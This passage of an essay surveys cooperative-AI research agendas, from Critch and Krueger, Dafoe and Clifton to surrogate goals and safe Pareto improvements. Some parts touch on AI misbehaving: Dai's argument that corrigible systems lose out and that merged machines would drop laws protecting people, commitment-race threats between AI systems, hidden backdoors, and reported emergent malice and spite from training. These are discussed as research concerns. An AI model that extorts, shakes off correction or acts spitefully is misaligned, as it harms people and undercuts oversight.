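Critch and Krueger reached a similar view from studying human extinction. They noted that most technical work on AI safety dealt with one person delegating to one system, and argued that this wouldn't last. Once somebody has a powerful system that follows instructions, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories will try to reproduce it. Critch and Krueger therefore expected that many people would soon be delegating to many systems. The agenda cites their paper as a recent safety agenda that partly emphasises cooperation.

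A breakthrough in understanding how one person can direct one system can therefore help researchers begin to understand larger groups, but it can also lead to harm. If companies immediately release the resulting systems, thousands will begin to interact before anyone has studied how they do so. Critch and Krueger observe that societies usually learn from premature releases but could not learn from one that caused extinction.

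"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" considers the possibility that people would cope with AI without special research. It cites two encouraging precedents. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and engineers run the internet's protocols with no formal hierarchy. Its counterexamples are the flash crash and the First World War, in which tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun. The paper leaves open which precedent fits AI better and argues only that it would be wise to work out technical solutions before an unstable world needs them.

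One of Critch and Krueger's proposals is to look for "human-compatible equilibria", roles in which nobody has much reason to replace a person with a machine. They describe a business owner who writes a blog and hands over its layout, then its headlines, and finally the writing itself to a firm that specialises in search rankings. Researchers could use program equilibrium to study such cases, modelling the person as a program and asking whether anyone would gain by swapping it for another. A trivial solution is a game that rewards only players who prove they are human, and Critch and Krueger wanted to know whether there are any others. The question bears directly on Dafoe's fear that machines will stop needing people as trading partners.

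Another proposal is that two institutions that each fear the other will take risks with a new technology could give each other some control over how they use it, for instance by requiring passwords from both before a system will run. In the agenda's terms this is a multilateral commitment device, which shows how much the two programmes overlap. But Dafoe and colleagues want to raise joint welfare in general, while Critch and Krueger ask whether a line of research makes extinction less likely.

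### Scoring the research areas

On 19 November 2020, less than four weeks before the date on the agenda, Critch published a post in which he scored ten existing research areas for their value to "existential safety", which he defined as preventing risks from AI comparable to human extinction or worse. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Three of the areas are the most directly relevant to the agenda.

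| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 6/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |

Preference learning, which is central to alignment, teaches machines what people want. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to make products people would buy and advertisements they would click on. He thought alignment research in general would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties.

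He expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He thought the most useful projects were those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because they might prevent destructive conflicts. But even these projects could help machines collude and gradually displace people.

Computational social choice uses algorithms to combine what individuals want into group decisions. Critch expected companies to sell well-aligned systems widely, until society became too fast and complicated for people to follow. People would then need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. If researchers developed the methods in advance, companies would find it harder to tell regulators that a demand was technically impossible. He thought leaving these questions to future AI systems was a terrible idea, because people would be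 less able to check the answers.

The scores support only part of the agenda. They favour work on institutions but put multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several of the agenda's authors specialised, close to the bottom. They are also one person's guesses and depend heavily on the assumption that alignment research mostly speeds up deployment.

Critch also gave a reason to worry about the number of operations AI systems perform. Suppose they perform some operation a million times, and each one has a small, independent chance of causing a catastrophe. For even a 55% chance that none does, the average operation must be 99.99994% safe, since $0.9999994^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.55$. Real failures often aren't independent. If the systems are identical copies in identical situations, either all of them fail or none does. The chance of avoiding any failure is then much higher than this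 calculation suggests, but every copy shares the same flaws.

### Christiano's question

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop methods for training AI on human preferences, replied beneath the post. He wrote that AI systems might competently pursue things nobody wants, and that developers who can better control what their systems try to do will reduce that danger. Critch had objected that using aligned AI to make the world safe came close to trying to take over the world. Christiano also opposed such plans, but pointed out that aligned AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements too.

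Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain after alignment, and asked which of them needed new technical research. He argued that if people's understanding of society is at risk, they need AI that represents their interests well, which sounded to him like ordinary alignment. If the law can't keep up, he thought people should improve it. He considered improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also favoured making AI better at the tasks most useful for guiding society.

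Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power doesn't automatically make society healthier. He argued that a system must also fit into society, and that whether it does depends on its structure as well as its goal. Other people need to be able to see what it is doing and that it is beneficial and fair, or they will fight over it. A very well-aligned system might redesign itself to meet these conditions, but he wanted developers to design systems that meet them from the start. He thought this was necessary to bring existential risk down to something like 3% or 1%, and expected the largest share of that risk to come from problems other than individual systems with the wrong goals.

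The two also disagreed about what makes companies release a product. Discussing research on robustness, which aims to keep systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, Critch treated reliability as nearly the only factor, so progress would just lead companies to release sooner. Christiano thought companies traded reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so better methods would also make the released product more reliable. The same empirical question applies to alignment research, and neither of them tried to settle it with data.

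One participant suggested that good alignment may be a precondition for work on many-party problems, because an AI can't help two people draw up a contract under a third person's rules unless it reliably does what each of them wants. Another argued that experiments on current agents might reveal new dangers that call for new rules. Christiano agreed that it would be premature to rule this out. He had wanted to understand why Critch saw such a large gap in importance between the research areas.

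Critch described the properties that systems should have, but he didn't name a specific technical problem that aligned AI and better institutions would fail to solve. Later pricing experiments give some support to both Critch and Christiano. The remedies that worked best in Garra's simulated market were damages and a new competitor, which are changes to institutions, as Christiano would expect. But it took experiments with AI agents to find out that a warning in the instructions wasn't enough. Bichler and colleagues also found that prices depended on how often agents revised their plans and how much of their rivals' history they saw. That is the kind of technical result Critch's answer had lacked, because it identifies a feature of a system's structure that matters to society even when the system's goal stays the same.

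### Would capable machines cooperate anyway?

If sufficiently capable AI systems will cooperate extremely well without special training, they may not need a separate field or Critch's programme to teach them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, considered this possibility in *trade or merge?* (2008). Dai observed that two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side lacks information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners of a larger company find it harder to make its staff serve their interests. Dai thought merging might suit AI systems much better than it suits companies, since two systems could create a third to act for both. Shulman's jointly built AI is a version of this idea.

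In 2019 Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he suggested that AI systems could merge by combining their utility functions, the numerical scores that represent what each one wants. The concert game shows what this would solve. Let the merged agent give Row's payoff a weight of $w$ and Column's a weight of $1-w$. It then values the two concerts at

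$$\text{Bach: } 4w + (1-w) = 1 + 3w, \qquad \text{Stravinsky: } 2w + 2(1-w) = 2,$$

and chooses Bach if $w$ is above one third. Nobody can break the agreement afterwards, because only one agent is left to act. But Row wants a high $w$ and Column a low one, so they still have to bargain over the weight before they merge.

The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines used the same laws among themselves as with people. Dai replied that machines able to merge would not need laws to keep peace among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to maintain the laws that protect people.

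His other conclusion complicates the agenda's division between cooperation and alignment. Some alignment researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut it down or change it. A corrigible system seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that answers to different people. If merging is a competitive advantage, this vertical safety measure puts a system at a horizontal disadvantage, and developers will be under pressure to drop the measure. Researchers who work on the two problems separately could easily miss this.

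Dai still held the concern in November 2025. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), his list of risks he had tried to make others understand, includes the danger that highly coordinated AI will lead to greater economies of scale and concentrate resources and power. Two comments on the post imply that alignment alone would not be enough. One reader argued that markets and governments would use only the parts of alignment research that served them, whatever happened to most people. Another replied that making AI safe meant overriding markets somehow, for example through international agreements.

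### The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe described a more hopeful version of the idea, which he called the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most tasks. The hypothesis is that AGI systems will become so good at cooperating that they can solve the world's coordination problems. If so, people could concentrate on alignment and leave the rest to AGI. Dafoe said Christiano and Shulman had made the case for it. He said they agreed with him that cooperation between such systems matters a great deal, but expected cooperative skill to come as a by-product.

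One of Dafoe's replies was that AI systems may have stranger goals than people. For example, an AI that cared only about average wealth would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles a company's value or destroys it. But strange goals needn't prevent a deal. Fearon's range of peaceful bargains exists even for states that care only about their average gain, and parties who want different things often have more to trade. The obstacle is uncertainty about what the other side wants, so this reply depends mostly on his other point, that AI systems may be opaque to one another.

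There is a serious objection to any forecast that machines will trust one another because they can inspect one another's code. An AI system's internal workings are harder to interpret than a person's face or a democracy's newspapers, and a bargainer has little reason to let its opponent examine them. Even full access might not reveal a hidden backdoor. The objection is less serious where machines can build up a record of past behaviour or use deposits and contracts, as people do.

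Dafoe's remaining argument was about timing, and it doesn't require the hypothesis to be false. He compared early work on cooperation to early work on safety. He thought markets would eventually have demanded reasonably well-behaved assistants, but that researchers motivated by safety may have brought the methods forward by a few years. Even if AGI will cooperate superbly, people will first have to get through years in which less capable systems bargain and compete on their behalf.

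Early investment in cooperative skills has a limited effect because companies will pay for agents that negotiate well, and much of the skill will be developed anyway. Researchers add most by working on problems that no customer pays to solve, such as protecting people outside a deal or enabling AI systems to make promises that rival companies' systems can check.

Some people in AI safety would rather have this skill come late. They hope AI will make great advances in medicine and materials while remaining socially naive, because such systems would be easier to manage and wouldn't outwit people. Dafoe said that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued for this fairly strongly, though he couldn't speak for them. He preferred the opposite order because rapid technical progress will bring disruption as well as benefits, and he wanted the world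 to be better at cooperating before it had to cope with both.

Experiments could settle part of this disagreement. If cooperation is a by-product of general ability, successive models should capture a growing share of the joint gains without special training, even when they meet unfamiliar partners, have secrets to protect and can't rely on a court. The study of supply contracts found an improvement of this kind, but the best model in *From Chats to Markets* still came close to the Pareto frontier in only about a fifth of its negotiations.

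A more direct test of Dafoe's hypothesis would be to train one model to cooperate and see how long it stays better at cooperating than newer general models without that training. If the lead disappeared with the next release, early work would have gained very little time. If it lasted for several generations, that would count against the by-product view. The hypothesis also depends on rival governments letting such systems negotiate for them, which neither result would test.

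## Earlier work on conflict between AI systems

Some people in AI safety had been studying how capable AI systems might threaten or fight one another, while others expected such systems to cooperate very well. Much of the research on conflict came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research charity, and its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us*, its main ethical aim is to reduce involuntary suffering, and it holds that large amounts of happiness can't easily outweigh extreme suffering. Its researchers call risks of suffering on an astronomical scale "s-risks".

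Threats are one way such suffering could come about, because an extortionist threatens whatever the target most wants to prevent. Baumann pointed out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) that threatening to kill people might be effective against an AI system that has learned what people value. Nobody would have that reason to hurt people if the system cared only about making paperclips, so success at alignment could make this particular danger worse.

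### What counts as a cooperation failure

In January 2020, eleven months before "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", the Center published Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. It concerns AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton wants to prevent "cooperation failures", or potentially catastrophic inefficiencies, among those who have such AI. These failures include war and other destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods.

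Coercion fits this definition less well than war does. A successful threat moves resources from the target to the threatener, which may be unjust but needn't be inefficient. Coercion becomes inefficient when the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, because then both usually lose.

Clifton defines a social dilemma exactly. Let $R$ be what each player gets if both cooperate and $P$ what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the other player gets $S$. The game is a social dilemma if

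$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T - R > 0 \text{ or } P - S > 0.$$

He calls $T-R$ greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and $P-S$ fear, the loss from being the only one to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Dafoe and colleagues use, both are 0.5. In their Stag Hunt, greed is −1 and fear is 1.2, so fear is the only reason to defect.

In Clifton's version of Chicken, each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Clifton lists this game among the classic social dilemmas, but it fails his third condition, $2R > T+S$, because both sides equal 0. This error doesn't affect his argument, which depends only on the possibility of a crash.

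### Why machines might make it worse

Clifton expects failed bargaining to cause greater losses as the parties involved become more powerful. He also expects AI systems to be better than people at making binding commitments, modifying themselves or building successors, and modelling one another.

| | Threatener threatens | Threatener does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
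| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

In the table, the target's payoff comes first, and the threatener carries out its threat if the target refuses. A threatener that could still change its mind would back down after a refusal, because the target has already chosen and carrying out the threat would lower the threatener's payoff by 2. A target that understands this will refuse, which makes the threat pointless.

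If the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat, the target gives in, because its payoff is −5 if it gives in and −10 if it refuses. People find it hard to commit themselves in this way. An AI system might do so by changing its own code, and a target that could read the code would know the threat was real.

Clifton also considers why commitment could be harder for machines. Evolution gave people signs of anger that are hard to fake, and AI systems have no equivalent. If developers can't interpret their systems well, rivals may not be able to check the systems' promises.

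### Commitment races

The target can also make commitments. If it first commits to never giving in, and the threatener learns of this, the threatener would gain nothing from a threat and lose 2. Whoever commits first therefore wins. Daniel Kokotajlo's post *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) described the resulting danger with agents that care only about the future consequences of their actions. He called them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

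Clifton's version of Chicken shows how strong the pressure to hurry can be. Suppose a driver expects that if she waits, the other driver will commit first, which leaves her with −1. She doesn't know whether he has already thrown out his steering wheel, and puts the chance at $r$. If she throws out hers now, she can expect

$$(1-r)\times 1 + r\times(-10) = 1 - 11r,$$

which is better than −1 whenever $r$ is below 2/11, or about 18%. She would accept nearly a one in five chance of a crash that is ten times as bad for her as giving way. If he reasons in the same way, both may commit before either sees what the other has done.

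In this argument, which agent commits "first" depends on how much each knows about the other when it commits, and need not match the order in time. An agent that studies its rival carefully will learn what the rival has committed to and adapt to it. The agent may do better to commit while still ignorant of its rival, though ignorance also makes a disastrous commitment more likely.

Clifton suggested a more careful kind of commitment, in which an agent could commit to carrying out its threat only if the other side refuses a particular split, rather than demanding the whole prize. If both sides calculate the split by the same rule, their commitments are compatible and neither has to carry out its threat.

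In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash rule, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose systems A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash rule gives each of them 50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, their claims total 117 units and they go to war. If they swapped rules, their claims would total only 83.

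Kokotajlo answered the obvious objection that intelligent systems would foresee this by arguing that they may have to commit before they have thought enough to do so. He reasoned that each gains by moving early, even though all would gain from waiting. He also considered the objection that people seldom make or carry out terrible threats. He replied that people do so more often where there is no law, and that a machine can alter code far more easily than a person can keep a lifelong vow. He mentioned a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but who fortunately couldn't bind herself to do it.

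Kokotajlo said that he wasn't certain the problem was a big one. Agents have reason to race to commit first only if early commitments influence others. An agent known to ignore threats gives its rivals no reason to hurry, but ignoring threats is itself a commitment, and the rivals have to learn of it in time. Clifton observed that greater transparency doesn't clearly help. It may let a country discover a rival's doomsday device before it is finished, but it can also encourage commitments by making them visible. In a game of chicken, a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

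### Surrogate goals

Some threats may be carried out whatever anyone does, and a surrogate goal is meant to reduce the damage they cause. It is an otherwise pointless goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann's post named it a year later.

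In Baumann's example, Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a harmless sphere instead of killing her.

Clifton extends his threat game by giving the target a representative with a surrogate goal. Suppose the representative refuses one threat in ten, as the target would have. If it refuses and the threatener attacks the surrogate goal, the target loses nothing. The threatener loses 1.9 from the attack instead of 2, so it has a slight reason to choose the surrogate goal.

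| Threat against | Target's average payoff | Threatener's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| What the target values | 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−10) = −5.5 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 4.3 |
| The surrogate goal | 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 0 = −4.5 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1.9) = 4.31 |

Both sides do better, though the target still loses 4.5 on average to extortion, which this method isn't meant to prevent. The arrangement also depends on the representative giving in as often as before. Since the attacks are now harmless, the target would like the representative to refuse every time, but the threatener would then return to threatening what the target really values.

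The representative therefore has to care about the surrogate goal, and the threatener has to believe that it does. After Alice changes her goals, she has a reason to keep quiet about spheres, so she should announce the change beforehand. An AI developer could avoid this problem by building in the surrogate goal from the start.

Baumann identified several other ways for the method to fail. Bob might threaten both Alice's life and the sphere to put more pressure on her. Baumann therefore suggested a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as avoiding ever larger spheres, so that Bob can raise the stakes without threatening Alice's life. The surrogate goal should also stay about as easy to threaten as the original. If new mining technology made platinum cheap, extortion would become more attractive, and if platinum became scarce, Bob might go back to death threats. In *Challenges to implementing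 surrogate goals*, Baumann added that the two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

A threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her relatives. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, Bob can no longer threaten the whole family with one sphere and may prefer the original threat. Alice might also protect her surrogate goal with another surrogate goal, and so on. Clifton noted that each new goal has to be a little more tempting to threaten than the last, so a long chain could leave her much worse off than the first step alone.

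### Simulated conflict

Clifton's other proposal replaces a war with a simulation of one. Two countries, Row and Column, dispute a territory worth $d$ to each. Row would win a war with probability $p$, and each side loses $c$ by fighting. If both fight, Row's expected payoff is $pd-c$ and Column's is $(1-p)d-c$. With $d=100$, $p=0.6$ and $c=20$, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Column surrenders | Column fights |
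|---|---|---|
| **Row surrenders** | 0, 0 | 0, 100 |
| **Row fights** | 100, 0 | 40, 20 |

Each side does better by fighting, whatever the other does. If both trust a simulator in which Row wins 60% of wars, they could run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. Row could then expect 60 and Column 40, because neither loses the 20 it would lose in a real war.

This is Powell's lottery with the odds calculated by a machine, and it has the same weakness. If Column lost the simulated war, a real one would still be worth 20 to it, so the countries would need some way to hold the loser to the result. They would also have to give the simulator honest information about their forces.

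Simulated conflict also appeals to the stronger side only when the weaker side would otherwise fight, which here means when $c$, the amount each side loses by fighting, is below 40. If $c$ were 50 instead of 20, a war would be worth 10 to Row and −10 to Column, so Column would surrender as soon as Row showed that it was willing to fight. Row would then get 100, compared with an average of 60 from the simulator, and would have no reason to use it.

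When countries' strength is secret, however, costlier wars make peace easier. Clifton cites a result by the political scientists Fey and Ramsay, who found that a settlement can always keep the peace only if war is costly enough. Because a weak country can pretend to be strong, the settlement has to give each side what it would expect from a war at its greatest possible strength. Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100, and a strong country expects to win it 75% of the time. If war costs each side 20, each must receive 55, which adds up to more than 100. If war costs each side 30, each must receive 45, and a settlement is possible.

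### How the two agendas differ

Dafoe and colleagues wanted to increase the benefits of cooperation, while Clifton wanted to avoid its worst failures. This explains most of the other differences between their agendas.

| | Clifton | Dafoe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Motive** | Preventing catastrophic losses | Raising joint welfare |
| **Time horizon** | The arrival of transformative AI, whenever that is | From existing systems onwards |
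| **Kind of AI** | Mostly powerful agents with broad goals | Cars, assistants, mediators and agents in games |
| **Method** | Mostly game theory, international relations and decision theory, with some machine learning | Mostly machine learning, informed by economics and political science |
| **Threats** | A central danger that needs countermeasures | Mainly a possible by-product of better cooperative skills |

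The contrast in the last row matters most in practice. Dafoe and colleagues hoped that improvements in coercion would largely cancel out. A surrogate goal is useful even if they don't, because it limits the damage when the two sides misjudge each other. Clifton also thought a world with one dominant actor might at first seem safer, since nobody would be left to fight, although research on international relations suggested the matter was less simple. Dafoe and colleagues assumed there would be many actors.

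The two agendas shared much of their theory, including Fearon's explanations of war and the study of programs that read each other's code. Both also included concerns that their own research could do harm. Clifton warned that a better understanding of commitment could make threats more effective, and that idealised models of rationality may have done harm in Cold War strategy. Despite this overlap, the text of "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" mentions only one recent safety agenda, by Critch and Krueger.

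The two lines of work soon met in the 2021 paper on normative disagreement, which Clifton and Dafoe wrote with others. In it, agents with different ideas of fairness failed to cooperate. Clifton had sketched the method behind the paper's tit-for-tat agents in January 2020, when he warned that permanent punishment would be extremely dangerous and suggested training more forgiving responses.

### Misreading a motive

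An agent can also start a conflict because it misunderstands its opponent, even after watching that opponent for a long time. Clifton shows this with the ultimatum game in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021). A Proposer offers a Responder a share $s$ of a pot worth 1. If the Responder accepts, they divide the pot that way. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose the Responder considers any offer below 0.4 unfair. Accepting an unfair offer lowers the Responder's payoff by $F$ because it wounds their pride. Rejecting it brings a benefit $I$ because a reputation for toughness leads to better offers later. The Responder then accepts an unfair offer $s$ only if $s$ is above $F+I$. A proud Responder with $F=0.15$ and $I=0.05$ and a calculating one with $F=0.05$ and $I=0.15$ both reject anything below 0.2, so observing more of these games can't distinguish them.

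Now they play a final game, and both know that no others will follow. Reputation no longer matters, so the calculating Responder will accept anything above 0.05, while the proud one still insists on more than 0.15. A Proposer who is 90% sure that the Responder is calculating compares two offers:

$$\text{just above } 0.05:\; 0.9\times 0.95 = 0.855, \qquad \text{just above } 0.15:\; 0.85.$$

The lower offer looks slightly better, but if the Responder is proud, it rejects it and both get nothing. In a dispute between armed states or powerful AI systems, the equivalent mistake would be to assume that a committed opponent is bluffing.

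Clifton admitted that he had chosen numbers that lead to a bad outcome. The Proposer makes the mistake only if it is at least 89.5% sure of the wrong explanation. If it thought both explanations equally likely, it would offer the safer amount. It could also tell the explanations apart by watching the Responder play a game that the Responder knew was its last. But nobody may have been able to make such observations before a high-stakes conflict.

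Clifton also proposed a partial remedy, which Rohin Shah summarised in the issue of his newsletter that covered the *Nature* comment. Before they bargain, agents could agree on a shared description of the game they are playing. Each has a reason to lie about this too, so an agent should walk away if the other's description is too far from its own.

### When research on conflict makes a difference

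Research aimed specifically at conflict would be unnecessary if capable AI systems would avoid costly conflict by themselves, or if alignment would prevent it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni examined both possibilities in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) and related posts. They concentrated on conflicts that the people in charge of the systems would not endorse after reflection, since better AI design won't stop leaders who really want a war.

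Systems that could make any commitment and prove any private fact could avoid many wars. The three researchers gave two reasons why systems might lack these abilities when they need them. Early in a race to develop AI, adopting technology that reveals a system's workings to a rival may be risky. Some commitments and proofs may also require an impractical amount of computation. Even systems with both abilities could make incompatible demands, as in a commitment race, or want to fight.

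A taste for conflict would shrink Fearon's range of peaceful bargains. In the $100 example, war was worth $30 to each state. Suppose each state is spiteful and subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. War is then worth 30 − 15 = 15 to each, and a share $x$ is worth $x - 0.5(100-x)$, which is more than 15 only if $x$ is above about $43. The range of acceptable shares shrinks from $30–$70 to about $43–$57, and it disappears if each state subtracts all of the other's payoff.

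Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers repeatedly keep whichever of several systems scores highest, a system can gain by lowering the others' scores. Developers could remove this incentive by not rewarding systems competitively, even if they couldn't predict or control the systems' other preferences. The researchers therefore argued that alignment might not be necessary for reducing conflict.

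They also argued that alignment might not be sufficient. An aligned system should consult its overseers before it does anything irreversible, but a war might already have killed them, or the system might have unintentionally distorted their judgement. The system might also have made commitments before anyone understood the consequences.

The researchers found it harder to answer the objection that aligned AI assistants could later do this research much faster than people can now. They accepted much of this objection and recommended leaving aside questions that can wait. They favoured guidance to stop aligned systems from making bad commitments early on, and research into how training produces spite. They showed how conflict research could make a difference, but did not estimate how likely these situations are. They expected most disagreement to be about such estimates.

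### The Center's position in 2025 and 2026

Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025. The Center's researchers still considered conflict a major risk factor for extreme suffering, according to its *2025 Plans*. They settled on two lines of work that year.

One line of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk concerns how language models acquire malicious personalities. The Center's researchers had helped discover that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, in as many as half of its answers. In its review of 2025, the Center also described unpublished experiments on whether training models on games with a fixed total to divide makes them more spiteful in general. These experiments follow up on the 2022 concern about preferences for conflict.

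The other line of work, on safe Pareto improvements, grew out of surrogate goals. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In Clifton's threat game, for example, both sides gain from the surrogate goal whatever the target's rate of refusal, as long as adopting the goal doesn't change how often the target refuses. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, which avoids the problem that caused the agents with different welfare functions to fail.

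An agent might still expect to do better by opting out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Overview* lists three obstacles: the change may encourage higher demands, make an agent look aggressive, or leave the parties disagreeing about which improvement to adopt. To illustrate the first, suppose two agents are dividing 100, and each either demands 60 or settles for 40. If both demand 60, they fight and end up with 10 each, so demanding 60 is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side does the same is below 40%. If they agree to renegotiate after a clash, so that each gets 30 instead of 10, demanding 60 is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 67%, so clashes may become more frequent even though each does less damage.

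In April 2026 the Center published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which includes testing whether current models make commitments that would rule them out. A month earlier, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) featured a talk on the subject by Nathaniel Sauerberg, a former fellow of the Center. The Center says that Clifton's 2020 agenda still influences its priorities, especially this work. Few people work on safe Pareto improvements, however. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center described its capacity as very limited and announced a four-week online course to bring in more researchers.

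## How the agenda was received and used

People in AI safety were among the agenda's first reviewers. Rohin Shah covered it in issue 133 of his *Alignment Newsletter*. The issue's audio edition came out on 13 January 2021, according to My Podcast Data's episode list. Shah later reviewed the *Nature* comment and asked how the research it proposed might lower existential risk.

### Shah's three routes

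Shah saw three ways the research could help. AI systems that can cooperate with any kind of agent should be less likely to fall into traps such as conflict, failed bargaining and commitment races. Systems good at cooperating with people in particular should be easier to align with their principals and work better with everyone else. Systems that help others cooperate could reduce the dangers of nuclear war, climate change and biological disasters.

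He felt best about helping others cooperate because he thought it had the most room for improvement. It is also the hardest to test, because researchers can measure how often two agents reach a deal in a game but can't run a hundred arms control negotiations with an AI mediator and a hundred without one. The closest evidence comes from experiments like those with the Habermas Machine, in which small groups discussed public questions and had little to lose by agreeing.

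### Reinforcement learning or language models?

Shah thought that fine-tuning a large language model (training it further) to be cooperative might work better than multi-agent reinforcement learning. By 2026, the dominant line of work on agents that cooperate in physical or simulated surroundings did start from language models, using them both to plan and to talk to partners, according to *LLawCo* (2026). But most of these systems were not trained the way Shah had in mind. Their designers either built a careful procedure around an existing model or had a weaker model learn from a stronger one. The Habermas Machine, which uses a model of how people will rank drafts, is closer to his suggestion.

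Capable language models aren't automatically good partners. *CooperBench* (2026) finds that coding agents working together do much worse than a single agent with the same total workload, so the trouble must lie largely in coordination. *COOP²* (2026) gives examples of how coordination can fail. In easy tasks, a leading agent gave each worker a separate job, but in harder ones it recognised that the agents had to work together and couldn't work out how.

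*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines models that fail to collaborate even when they would lose nothing by helping. It cites a finding by Piedrahita and colleagues that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, free-ride more in public-goods games. Koster and colleagues' investment game with equal sharing is an example of a public-goods game.

An agent that calculates its own payoff well will keep its coins in that game. It should also bargain well over a supply contract, because a good deal benefits both sides. Progress in AI could therefore produce better bargainers without producing more generous contributors. But self-interest can't explain why models fail to help when helping is free, so they must also lack some skill or inclination.

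Reinforcement learning is still useful. The Overcooked agents that people rated most cooperative had learned by self-play in many different kitchens. Shah has so far been right about which models researchers would use, but there is much less evidence on whether fine-tuning those models to cooperate works better than the alternatives.

### What others took from the agenda

Dedicated funding soon followed the workshop and the *Nature* comment. The Centre for the Governance of AI credits the agenda with the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a $15 million charity. In July 2022, Shah's newsletter advertised a job leading the design of a large Cooperative AI contest with the Foundation and DeepMind.

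The Cooperative AI Foundation also teaches the subject in an online course. The unit *Cooperative Infrastructure* assigns the agenda's section on institutions and includes a question on how identification and reputation systems could support cooperation. The opening unit, *What is Cooperative AI?*, focuses on risks from interacting AI systems and leaves most of the opportunities for later.

Kate Larson, one of the agenda's authors, used its four capabilities to organise a lecture, *Cooperative AI*, at the University of Waterloo in January 2025. In the part on understanding, she described models of traffic that include both drivers who reason about other road users and drivers who don't. These models matched human driving well compared with alternatives. A self-driving car that planned for both kinds of driver also coped with populations of drivers who took different amounts of risk.

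Under institutions, Larson discussed whether people share rewards according to the Shapley value, a well-known mathematical standard of fairness. The Shapley value gives nothing to a player who adds nothing, but in four games with such a player, at most 14 of 74 participants gave that player nothing. Most people did give equal rewards to players who contributed equally. These experiments suggest that people can find a rule too harsh even if it meets this standard.

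Larson listed a language model that writes to fit an intention as a future direction for communication, but Cicero had already done this in 2022. She also repeated the *Nature* comment's claim that cooperation is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. A month later, Dafoe took a weaker position in his 80,000 Hours interview.

In *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Li (2024) made the four capabilities one step in a procedure for designing systems in which people and machines work together. The designer first chooses a general pattern of collaboration and who takes part, then the capabilities the parties need, how people will give feedback and which algorithm will use that feedback. For the choice of who takes part, Li reused six arrangements from an illustration in the agenda, ranging from two people cooperating to whole organisations.

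The survey draws on 134 articles and uses the capabilities mainly as headings for sorting some of them. Some capabilities also fit the subject better than others. In many of the systems Li reviewed, a person trains or advises a machine for a shared purpose, and Li requires a shared goal even when people and machines debate. Parties who want the same thing seldom need binding promises, so commitment matters little in such systems.

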